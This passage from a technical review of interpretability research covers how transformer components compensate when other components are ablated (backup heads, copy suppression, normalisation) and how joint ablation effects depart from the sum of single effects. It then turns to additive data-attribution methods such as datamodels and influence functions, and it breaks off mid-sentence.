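A few neurons often account for much of the repair in an MLP layer. On over 40% of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one late head restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect, in a layer with 11,008 neurons. The most active neurons usually had negative effects in the intact network, as erasure requires. Different neurons compensated on different prompts. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens. Around 40% of the neurons in a layer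 also made small changes that largely cancelled out, so a few erasure neurons explain only part of the repair.

Attention heads can also suppress predictions. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers. If earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit, which corrects overconfident copying. When the copying head is ablated, head 10.7 has nothing left to suppress, so it stops lowering the logit and this offsets part of the loss. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this explains 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task.

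### How much each mechanism contributes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair on the IOI task into three parts that add up to almost exactly the whole. They zero-ablated heads that retrieve the right name and measured how much two copy-suppression heads weakened their suppression, how the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers changed, and how much the final normalisation added. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the three parts came to 0.97 logits, with 0.32 from weaker suppression, 0.51 from the other components, and 0.14 from normalisation.

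The 0.51 is the net change across every other component, so it would include the effects of both backup heads and MLP neurons that suppress the answer less.

To test whether the responses matter, Gupta and colleagues ablated the retrieval heads again in six Pythia models and forced selected components to keep their normal output at the answer position. All figures are losses in the logit difference:

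| Model | Lost directly | Actual loss | Backup heads held fixed | Backup and suppressor heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, compensation more than made up for the direct loss, and most of that compensation depended on the suppressor heads. In the largest model, over two thirds of the direct loss reached the output. Larger models had less suppression that could be relaxed, about 5% of the intact logit difference at 12 billion parameters compared with 25% at 410 million.

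Backup heads still mattered in the large models. In the 12-billion-parameter model, holding them fixed raised the loss by 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the remaining attention heads was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that other heads made opposing changes that cancelled most of the benefit, but they did not test this. The positive response was also spread across more heads, with 34 supplying 90% of it at 12 billion parameters, compared with one at 1 billion.

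Networks also compensate for damage other than ablation. When Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to store the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at low numerical precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

### A reaction, or opposition that was already there?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that the components credited with "self-repair" do the same thing before and after an ablation, rather than detecting damage and responding to it. These components counteract an upstream signal in proportion to its strength, so they counteract it less when the ablation weakens it.

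An ordinary ablation can't test this, because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of a signal gradually. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then set these core neurons to values between those for a true statement and its false counterpart. On their scale $\lambda$, 1 is the normal value, 0 is the midpoint and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. If a downstream component reacts in proportion to the signal, its contribution to the right answer should follow a straight line:

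$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma$ means that the component opposes the core neurons. For example, with an own contribution of 0.5 and a slope of −1, the component lowers the right answer's margin by 0.5 in the intact network and raises it by 0.5 at the midpoint. In an ablation study, this change would look like a backup becoming active, although neither the component's own contribution nor its slope has changed.

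Of 81 downstream units (neurons and other directions in the weights), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths explained 65% to 91% of the variance in responses at two others, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten indirect object identification (IOI) heads that the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the upstream signal.

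This is good evidence that much of what looks like repair is a graded response already present in the intact network, but weaker evidence that all self-repair works this way. Ahmad and colleagues chose the downstream units because those units write words about truth and falsity, and three of the ten IOI heads didn't fit. The two extra signal strengths lay between the fitted ones, so testing them couldn't rule out other smooth curves. Outside the fitted range, the response levelled off.

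The results also suggest why Rushing and Nanda saw so much variation between tokens. Zero, mean and resample ablations each move a component to a point on the $\lambda$ scale that differs from prompt to prompt, so even a component with a regular response would look erratic.

### Why would a network do this?

Nobody ablates a language model's components in normal use, so robustness to ablation seems to have no benefit. Wang and colleagues suggested that it comes from dropout, a training method that randomly sets some activations to zero at each step, so the network has to cope with missing parts. But McGrath and colleagues' model compensated strongly and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. They conjecture a similar explanation, that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that tolerate such failures.

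Training a network on a task can change how strongly it compensates when a component used for that task is removed. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), the self-repair of name mover 9.9 grew steadily as GPT-2 small trained on IOI sentences, until its behaviour shifted abruptly. Any of the explanations here could account for that result, so we can't infer the cause from it.

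Rushing and Nanda discuss a broader explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that the residual stream carries an estimate of the answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads can make the same correction, so once the earliest one makes it, the others have nothing left to correct. If that head is ablated, the error is still there when the stream reaches the next head, which can then correct it. As evidence, they report that backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, and start doing so on IOI sentences when they receive the input that the name movers normally get. Some heads also contribute less when their own output is added to their input, as if the correction had already been made. However, previous-token and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair, and the hypothesis fits poorly with circuits such as the S-inhibition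 heads, where each stage depends on the one before.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) reports a related kind of correction that occurs even without ablation. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers tended to write partly opposite vectors to the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern was absent early in training but developed before any fine-tuning. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more. Removing the contribution often made the next layer write in the missing direction, which resembles self-repair.

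However, Patrawala and colleagues did not find this correction between neighbouring layers in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Researchers have documented self-repair most thoroughly in GPT-2, so the correction can't be its general cause. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones, but this explanation remains untested.

The remaining explanation is that self-repair is a side effect. Normalisation controls the scale of activations, and copy suppression improves calibration, which is how closely the model's probabilities match how often it is right. Both are useful in an intact network and also produce apparent repair after an ablation. Gupta and colleagues found that in their four smaller models, the answer's lead over the other name rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell. Late suppression may correct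 this overshoot. The two largest models showed no overshoot and had little suppression, which fits this account but doesn't establish it.

The side-effect explanation has the most direct support, because researchers have measured what normalisation and suppression do in intact networks. It doesn't fully explain why some heads supply an answer only after a component is removed, and the iterative hypothesis is a more natural explanation for these heads. A decisive test would train matched networks with and without the proposed cause, but none of these papers reports one.

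### Weak repair in tabular models

Tabular foundation models are transformers that take a table of labelled examples and predict the missing labels in a second table. Skipping a layer in one of these models worsens the predictions read out from the next layer, but the predictions from later layers recover. This recovery may be self-repair, or the later layers may not have depended on the skipped layer.

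Measuring direct effects can distinguish repair from redundancy. Researchers resample-ablated one layer at a time in four tabular models, LimiX-2M, Mitra, TabICL and TabFM, on 15 two-class datasets. They counted each layer on each dataset as a case of repair if its direct effect was substantial but its total effect was small, and as a case of redundancy if both were small. Repair accounted for 0 to 11% of cases, depending on the model, and redundancy for 16 to 78%. Unlike in Chinchilla, compensation did not grow with the direct effect in any of the four models.

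This suggests that not every transformer repairs itself, though the test covered few models and only two-class problems. Ablating whole layers could also miss repair between individual heads. The evidence for language models covers several families (GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Chinchilla), but the models in these ablation experiments have at most 12 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

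### What compensation does to a single-ablation score

Redundancy and compensation both reduce the effect of ablating a single component, but they produce different patterns of results. The table shows three small examples of ablating component A, component B or both. Positive numbers are losses.

| Relationship | Output | Direct effect of A | Single effect of A | Single effect of B | Joint effect |
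|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive redundancy: B already does the same job | larger of A and B, both 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup: B rises from 0 to 1 when A disappears | A + B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Suppression: B subtracts 70% of A | A + B | 1 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 |

An additive model built from the effects of removing one component at a time fails to predict the effect of removing both components of a backup pair or a redundant pair. Only the direct effect distinguishes the two cases. If a component has a large direct effect but removing it alone has a small effect, something must be compensating for it, and comparing the other components' direct effects before and after the ablation shows where. With passive redundancy, both effects are zero, so neither reveals the redundancy.

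When B suppresses A, each single effect correctly describes the result of ablating that component alone. Their sum, −0.4, is still wrong for ablating both, because ablating B helps only when A is present for B to suppress.

When the changes are small, the effects of ablating heads still nearly add despite rescaling. In the earlier example, ablating one head lowered the logit by 0.31, well below the head's direct effect. If a second head has the same direct effect and ablating it shortens the stream by the same amount, ablating both lowers the logit by 0.63, compared with 0.62 from adding the two separate effects.

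Self-repair can make a component look less important without making an additive model inaccurate. If a suppressor always subtracts 70% of whatever two heads write, ablating either head changes the output by 30% of that head's direct effect, and ablating both changes it by 30% of their combined direct effect, so the effects still add. They stop adding if the ablated set includes the suppressor, or if the suppression can't decrease any further. Gupta and colleagues observed the second limit. In GPT-2 XL, the suppressor heads normally subtracted 0.41 logits, and ablating ten retrieval heads reduced that by 0.32 logits. In Pythia-410M, ten ablations removed nearly all of the suppression. Once the suppression is gone, any further loss reaches the output in full unless other components compensate.

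## How far does joint ablation depart from the sum of single ablations?

In GPT-2 small, ablating a well-studied set of eleven heads together does about twice the damage that their single effects add up to. The developers of conditional co-ablation, a method for finding backup heads, measured this on the Mary-and-John task. They zero-ablated the three name movers and the eight backup name movers one at a time, then in groups. The intact logit difference was 2.57, and the table shows how far each ablation lowered it:

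| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Joint effect ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

A random set of the same size was roughly additive.

Within each group, the effects are slightly sub-additive. The excess comes from the interaction between the groups, which is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than all eleven single effects combined. Erramilli's losses for the same two groups were larger, but the joint effect was a similar multiple of the sum of the two group effects (2.3, compared with 2.2 here).

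Removing the name movers also changes how the backups interact with one another. In the intact network, the eight backups are sub-additive, meaning that ablating them all reduces performance by less than the sum of their single effects. Once the name movers are gone, the same eight heads are super-additive. Ablating one then reduces performance by 0.102 on average, which sums to 0.82 for eight, but ablating all eight together reduces it by 1.02.

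The researchers also removed the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs, so the backups couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, a little over half of the 1.02. The other 0.45 comes from removing what the backups were already writing in the intact network.

The interaction builds up gradually. When the researchers scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter, the average damage from ablating one backup rose in almost equal steps, from 0.047 to 0.104. This pattern is consistent with a constant cross term between the two changes, but not with a backup that switches on at some threshold.

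### Finding backups by the growth in their effect

Conditional co-ablation needs a primary set $S$, here the three name movers, and ranks every other head by how much its effect grows once $S$ is gone. A researcher first ablates head $u$ in the intact network and records the change in all the output logits, $\delta z_u$. The researcher then ablates $S$, ablates $u$ as well, and records the further change, $\delta z_{u|S}$. The score is the difference in size between the two changes:

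$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the intact network's probability for token $i$, and $\bar v$ is the average logit change weighted by those probabilities. The size of a change is thus its variance across the vocabulary, which is unaffected by shifting all logits equally, since that doesn't change the probabilities. The researchers average this variance over prompts.

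The signed difference $\delta z_{u|S} - \delta z_u$ exactly equals the sum of all interactions that link $u$ to one or more members of $S$. When $S$ contains three name movers, these are three pairwise interactions, three three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. The method gives only their total, in which interactions of opposite sign cancel, but scoring 141 heads takes only 283 ablation measurements, half as many as measuring the pairwise interactions alone.

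The second measurement exposes dormant backups, which can look identical to irrelevant heads in the intact network. In the developers' proof of this, the output along some direction is

$$q + (1-q)\,a$$

where $a$ is the backup's activation and $q$ is 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are gone. While $q = 1$, the term containing $a$ vanishes, so the backup has no gradient and no single effect, just like an irrelevant head. After the primary heads are removed, the output is simply $a$, and ablating the backup destroys it.

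The proof covers only scores that a researcher computes from one component's own record, so it doesn't rule out comparing components with one another. For example, a researcher can rank heads in the intact network by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers. This ranking recovers the known backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation does. Real backups also aren't fully dormant, since the eight in GPT-2 small directly contribute 0.57 to the intact logit difference.

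### How well the method recovers the known backups

The main test is whether the eight backups that Wang and colleagues identified rank above the other 133 candidate heads. The score is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup outranks a randomly chosen other head, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Score used to rank the heads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single effect in the intact network | 0.603 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop in the intact network | 0.665 |
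| Effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Similarity of activity to the name movers in the intact network | 0.93 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from subtracting the intact effect, because a head that always has a large effect would otherwise rank highly. Gradient scores benefit in the same way, with the difference between AtP\* scores before and after removal raising their AUC to 0.938.

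Several controls support the result. Removing other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for damage, size of output change and depth, lowered the AUC to about 0.40. Within layers 9 to 11, where all eight backups are, the AUC was 0.909, so the method isn't just picking late heads. Holding the normalisation denominators at their intact values raised the AUC to 0.983, which rules out rescaling as the source of the signal. Mean and resample ablation gave AUCs of 0.974 and 0.961.

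The labels favour the method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effects after knocking out the name movers. A second reference set avoids this circularity by using only information about the intact network. It contains five heads that attend to and copy the right name but contribute little. The method's AUC for these heads was 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

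Despite the high AUC, only four of the top eight heads are documented backups, although the other four may also compensate. Removing the name movers and the method's top eight heads gave logit differences that were off by an average of 0.99 from those obtained by removing the documented backups. With eight random heads instead, the average error was 1.24, so the method's selection reproduces the known intervention only moderately better than chance.

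The researchers also tested whether adding the top eight heads to an incomplete circuit makes it respond to name-mover removal as the full network does. The gap between the two responses, which they call incompleteness, fell from 0.474 to 0.236. Adding heads chosen only by their effect after removal, a poor way to find the backups, reduced it further, to 0.181. A circuit can therefore match the network's total response without containing the right heads.

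Some of these figures differ between two versions of the paper, and those given here come from the full results tables. The other version gives 0.815 instead of 0.665 for the best intact-network attribution baseline, and reports incompleteness falling from 0.75 to 0.21. Both versions report 0.941 for the method.

Evidence beyond the eight labelled heads is weaker. Across twelve tests on four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, the score's rank correlation with repair averaged only 0.12, with repair measured by holding each head at its intact output. In eight other models, the researchers removed the main induction heads and ten more heads that the method selected. This damaged copying more than removing ten random heads in every model, but removing heads chosen by AtP\* did about as much damage on average.

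### A single effect already contains an interaction

The gap between noising and denoising shows that even one component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the gap from causal mediation analysis, which splits a total effect into the parts carried by different paths. Changing the input from clean to corrupted changes both a head's output and the information that bypasses the head on the residual stream.

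Let $Y(r,m)$ be the output when the rest of the network runs on input $r$ and the component has its activation from input $m$, with $c$ for clean and $k$ for corrupted. Then

$$\underbrace{Y(c,c)-Y(c,k)}_{\text{noising}} = \underbrace{Y(k,c)-Y(k,k)}_{\text{denoising}} + \text{INT}$$

$$\text{INT} = Y(c,c)-Y(k,c)-Y(c,k)+Y(k,k)$$

The denoising effect is the pure indirect effect, which travels only through the component. The noising effect also contains INT, the interaction between the component and its bypass.

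That interaction is large for name mover 9.9. Restoring its clean activation in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting it in a clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294, so INT is −2.281. The head ranks first of 144 by denoising and twelfth by noising. For induction head 5.5, denoising has the smaller effect, at 0.020 compared with 1.082 for noising. The corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names, so there is no repetition for this head's signal to act on.

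INT also depends on how far the prompts differ. If $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are the changes in the component's output and in its bypass, then

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|$$

where $\Psi$ is the output as a function of the residual stream, $\bar H$ is its average matrix of second derivatives over the region that the changes span, and the maximum is taken over the same region. INT vanishes if either change is zero or if the later layers respond additively to the two changes. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the activations of six heads gradually from clean to corrupted values, the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

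How well noising and denoising agree on which heads matter depends partly on how much the corruption changes the prompt. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation across heads was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word between singular and plural. On the Mary-and-John task, it was 0.919 when the corruption swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With the unrelated names, it fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. It was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on a task about completing a later year. These correlations give heads with tiny effects as much weight as important ones, so they may overstate the disagreement about the main heads.

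In 99 of 129 small transformers that a compiler built from known programs, INT was effectively zero for every component and input tested. A method that works on these artificial networks may therefore still fail on trained ones.

INT doesn't by itself make an additive model inaccurate. For the joint noising of a set $A$, the full decomposition is

$$D(A) = \sum_{i \in A}\big(\text{PIE}_i + \text{INT}_i\big) + \sum_{T \subseteq A,\ |T| \ge 2} I(T)$$

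where $\text{PIE}_i$ is the pure indirect effect of head $i$ and $I(T)$ is the interaction among the patched heads in $T$. The first sum is the total of the single noising effects, so an additive model built from those effects already includes every INT and misses only the second sum. Mixing the two procedures is another matter. The denoising effects of the three name movers add up to 4.48, while their noising effects add up to 0.20, because corrupting name mover 9.6 on its own improves the answer.

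### Why ablating every head costs less than ablating 26

Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads with their outputs on the corrupted prompts, which lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Replacing the outputs of only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it by 4.75. The larger ablation lowered the logit difference less on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few extreme prompts can't explain the result.

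The other 118 heads change from helpful to harmful when the circuit is ablated. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 in the intact network but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit is ablated, because without the circuit they push towards the wrong name. The interaction between the two groups is therefore −2.52, and the joint effect is 0.59 times the sum of the group effects.

A limit on the possible damage can't explain this, because ablating only the circuit lowers the logit difference more than ablating every head. If the intact value was near the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, ablating every head left the two names with almost equal logits, while ablating the circuit left the wrong name's logit about 1 higher. Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't identify which of the 118 heads cause the reversal.

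### Do the backups really take over?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested the eight backups individually, and their results don't fit the usual account. If a backup replaces the name movers, ablating it should cost more once they are gone. Positive numbers in the table are losses in the logit difference:

| Backup head | Behaviour reported by Wang and colleagues | Effect with name movers intact | Effect with name movers ablated |
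|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| 9.7 | Attends to "John" | 0.336 | 0.364 |
| 11.2 | Attends to "John" | −0.359 | 0.237 |

Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers (heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) barely change. The largest growth is in heads 10.2 and 11.2, which behave differently, and 11.2 harms the task in the intact network.

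These results conflict less with the conditional co-ablation results than they appear to. The average effect of ablating one of the eight heads rises from 0.056 to 0.189 in this table, and from 0.046 to 0.102 in the co-ablation experiments, so both studies find that the backups matter more as a group after the name movers are ablated. They also agree about head 10.6, whose direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 in the co-ablation experiments. They still disagree about whether all eight heads should be called backups.

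The co-ablation experiments mainly set heads to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a paired prompt with three unrelated names. Resampling hardly changed the co-ablation ranking, which suggests that the replacement value isn't the main cause of the difference between the two studies' results. But the resampled values came from other Mary-and-John prompts, so the check didn't test the replacement Vaidyanathan and colleagues used.

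The measures differ more. Conditional co-ablation scores the size of the change across the whole vocabulary, whereas the table shows signed changes in the logit difference. Less than 1% of each backup's measured effect lies along the direction that separates the two names, so a head can receive a high growth score while its effect on the right answer stays the same. Wang and colleagues used another measure, the head's direct contribution to the logits. That contribution can rise without ablation of the head doing more damage, if other heads would compensate.

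The backup heads plausibly compensate for one another, because once the name movers are gone, ablating the backups together has a larger effect than the sum of ablating each alone. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 might each be replaceable but still matter as a group. Testing this would require removing the name movers, then ablating the three heads separately and together and recording both measures on the same prompts.

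INT doesn't identify the backups either. Head 10.10 has an INT of −0.368, which looks like redundancy, but it barely interacts with the name movers. Head 11.2 has an INT of only 0.002 but the largest interaction with the name movers, 0.596. INT measures a head's interaction with the rest of the network as a whole, so it can't show which components the head could replace.

### How the grouping changes the answer

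The 30 heads that *The Communication Map of a Transformer* groups by their weights offer another test in GPT-2 small. The task is to copy a block of random tokens, and the measure is how much lower the loss is on the second copy than on the first. Mean ablation destroyed the following shares of this gain:

| Heads ablated | Share of the gain destroyed |
|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1.9% |
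| The other 24 heads | 13.5% |
| Head 4.11 and the other 24 | 72.9% |
| All 30 | 94.7% |

Whether the community is super-additive or sub-additive depends on how it is divided, because the joint effect stays the same while the sum of the parts changes. The sum is 76.2% for a division into three parts, which makes the community super-additive, and 133.7% for a division into the five induction heads and the other 25, which makes it sub-additive.

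The two results reflect different relationships between heads. Ablating head 4.11 and the other 24 heads together causes nearly five times the sum of their separate effects, which is consistent with several heads being able to supply the same information. The induction heads use the output of earlier heads, so damage to either stage disrupts the same computation. Once one group has been ablated, less than 100% of the benefit from copying remains to be lost, unless copying becomes harmful. The paper treats the excess over the three-part sum as a sign of redundancy. This is reasonable for that division but doesn't describe every relationship in the community.

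The two-part comparison also varies between models. In GPT-2 medium, ablating the five induction heads destroyed 4.7% of the gain, and ablating the other 42 heads in the community destroyed 75.4%. Ablating all 47 together destroyed 93.4%, which is super-additive because the separate effects sum to only 80.1%.

Interactions can differ in sign even among components of the same type. On the year-completion task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the second and third MLP layers of GPT-2 small separately reduced performance by 0.374 and 0.517, while ablating both reduced it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The first MLP layer had negative interactions with each of the next three. The positive interaction suggests that the second and third layers are partly redundant, although earlier researchers had described these layers as a chain.

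### Interactions across layers in a larger model

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, looked for the same kind of interaction in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. An automated search found circuits of up to six components for five versions of the Mary-and-John task. Three of the circuits contained both an attention head and an MLP layer. In each of those three, Khemais zero-ablated one head and one MLP layer, separately and together.

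The interactions in the three pairs were 6.6%, 12.4% and 32.7% of the summed sizes of the single effects. In the pair with the smallest interaction, both ablations were harmful, and the joint loss was slightly less than the sum of the single losses. In the other two, the joint effect was larger in magnitude than the sum. Khemais found no rule that predicted the interaction's sign from the single effects. There is a mathematical reason to expect none, since the sign depends on how the first change reaches the later component and how that component responds. Three pairs, each tested on one version of the task, are too few to estimate how large such interactions usually are.

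Khemais also measured larger sets in five small transformers trained on a synthetic task. The interaction between ablations in different layers had a median size of 0.59 logits. Adding up the components' direct effects, which ignores how the network would respond, gave a prediction that was off by a median of only 0.30 logits. Responses within layers and interactions between layers partly cancelled, so measuring each layer's full effect separately and adding the results was less accurate than ignoring the responses altogether.

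### Sub-additive features in a single-cell model

In Geneformer, a transformer that processes gene activity in individual cells, the effects of ablating features together are nearly always sub-additive, meaning smaller than the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. Kendiukhov (2026) ablated features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations using many units, only a few of them active at once, in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*. The ratio of joint to summed effects averaged 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. Of 5,000 measured effects of triples on later features, 94.1% were sub-additive and only seven were super-additive.

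Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens as more features are involved, but pairwise interactions alone would make the ratio of the joint effect to the sum of single effects fall. Suppose three features each have an effect of 1 and every pair has a ratio of 0.74, so each pairwise interaction is −0.52. Without a three-way interaction, the joint effect would be 3 − 1.56 = 1.44, and the ratio would be 0.48. The measured ratio is 0.59, so by this calculation the three-way interaction slightly offsets the pairwise ones.

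If the ratio compares unsigned effect sizes, it can also fall below 1 when the effects add exactly, because effects with opposite signs cancel. For normally distributed effects of equal spread and random sign, exact additivity would give average ratios of about 0.71 for pairs and 0.58 for triples, close to the measured values. No ratio could exceed 1, so super-additivity would be impossible. Features from the same biological pathway probably tend to push in the same direction, which counts against cancellation as the explanation. But the one triple that mixed pathways had a ratio of 0.56, no closer to additivity than the rest. Comparing the signed effects would show whether cancellation explains the low ratios.

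### What the sign does and doesn't identify

Researchers use "redundancy" for two opposite interactions. In the copying experiment, it means that joint ablation does more damage than the sum of the single ablations (super-additive damage), which happens when one component can replace another. In Geneformer, it means that joint ablation does less damage than the sum (sub-additive damage), which happens when two ablations destroy much the same thing.

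The sign also depends on which network the measurement starts from. INT starts from the corrupted network, so substitutes make it negative, but they make the interaction between two ablated heads positive. The backups that Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied can therefore have a negative INT and a positive interaction with the name movers.

Even with the starting point fixed, a positive interaction doesn't prove that one component replaces another. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 causes a loss of 1.21, and ablating negative name mover 10.7 causes a gain of 1.25, so an additive model predicts almost no change from ablating both. The actual loss is about 0.60. Head 10.7 does less harm when head 8.6 is missing, so removing head 10.7 helps less, and neither head takes over the other's function. The ratio of joint to summed effects is about −17, but this is meaningless because the sum is close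 to zero. Ratios are useful only when the single effects have the same sign and are not too small.

Negative interactions also have several causes. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head that supplies its signal have negative interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503, as expected when one stage depends on another. The 118 heads outside the circuit produce a negative interaction by changing from helpful to harmful. A negative interaction also appears when the measure can't fall any further, even if the components have no special relationship.

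Further interventions can separate some of these explanations. For a positive interaction, holding the second component at its intact output after removing the first shows whether it was actively compensating. For a negative one, weakening both components instead of removing them keeps the output away from its lower limit, so an interaction that persists must have another cause. An interaction near zero can hide larger ones that cancel. Removing name mover 9.9 alone raises the effect of ablating backup 10.10 by 0.050, but removing all three name movers changes it by −0.015, so interactions with the other two must cancel the first.

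## When do the effects of training examples add up?

Additive models should suit data attribution because each training example has so little effect on its own. Under good conditions, adding up the examples' scores predicts the effect of removing random groups of examples well, whether researchers fit the scores to retrained networks or estimate them from derivatives. The predictions become less reliable for groups of similar examples, which are often the groups people want to remove or select.

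### Two routes to a score

A datamodel predicts a network's output on one test example from which training examples the network saw. Ilyas and colleagues draw $m$ random subsets of equal size, train a network from scratch on each subset $S_j$, and record the correct-class margin $f(S_j)$ on the test example. They then choose the constant $b$ and the scores $w_i$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(b+\sum_{i\in S_j}w_i-f(S_j)\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$$

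The first term is ordinary least squares. The second penalizes nonzero scores, so many examples get a score of exactly zero. The penalty matters because each training example has its own score to estimate. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, a fit to 300,000 networks without the penalty made worse predictions for new subsets than a fit to 10,000 networks with it.

An influence function needs only one network, trained on all $N$ examples. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on training example $i$, $\phi$ the quantity of interest (such as the loss on a test example), and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, all evaluated at the trained weights. The estimated change in $\phi$ from removing example $i$ is

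$$\hat D(i)=\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell_i$ is the example's contribution to the gradient of the training loss. Multiplying it by $H^{-1}$ gives the shift in the weights when the example is removed, and multiplying that shift by $\nabla\phi$ gives the resulting change in the output.

For a group $A$, the estimate uses the sum of the members' gradients. $H$ and $\nabla\phi$ are the same for every group, so the group's estimate is exactly the sum of its members' estimates. Retraining doesn't have this property, because removing $A$ also removes its share of the curvature, $H_A=\frac1N\sum_{i\in A}\nabla^2\ell_i$. When $\phi$ is linear in the weights, a better estimate is

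$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla\phi^\top (H-H_A)^{-1}\sum_{i\in A}\nabla\ell_i$$

Koh and colleagues call this the one-step Newton approximation and found that it closely matched retraining on most of the datasets they tested it on. The approximation isn't additive, because each removed example changes the matrix that multiplies the gradients of the other removed examples. Influence function estimates add up only because they hold the curvature fixed and treat $\phi$ as linear.

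### How well fitted scores predict

On new random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set, the datamodels' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the true margins. The correlation was this high partly because Ilyas and colleagues averaged the true margin over 100 networks trained on each subset, which removed most of the randomness of training. They also pooled 10,000 test images, so part of the correlation reflects differences between easy and hard images, which the constant $b$ captures without any scores. But their plots for three individual images also show a strong linear relation.

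A harder test used the same scores to predict the effect of removing chosen images from the full training set. For each test image, the researchers removed between 10 and 1,280 training images, chosen in five ways. Three ways took the images nearest to the test image by a measure of similarity or influence, and the other two took those with the highest or lowest datamodel scores. On CIFAR-10, predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.96, using scores fitted to networks trained on 50% of the data. On satellite photographs, the correlation was 0.90, using scores fitted to networks trained on 75% of the data. Larger sets tend to have larger effects, which raises these figures, but the correlations were even higher when calculated separately for each way of choosing images. None of the sets exceeded 2.6% of the CIFAR-10 training data.

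Ilyas and colleagues also fitted CIFAR-10 scores using subsets that kept 10%, 20% or 75% of the training data. These scores still predicted the effects of removals well, but each fraction suited different kinds of removal. For one test image, the 10% scores identified a set of near-duplicates in the training data that the 50% scores missed. This can happen because a regression score averages an image's effect over many subsets. If any one of five interchangeable images is enough, an image matters only when the other four are absent. Its score is therefore $0.9^4 = 0.66$ when each subset keeps 10% of the data, but only $0.5^4 = 0.06$ when each keeps half.

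### The linear datamodeling score

The standard test for both kinds of score is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). A researcher draws random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of equal size, retrains on each, and computes

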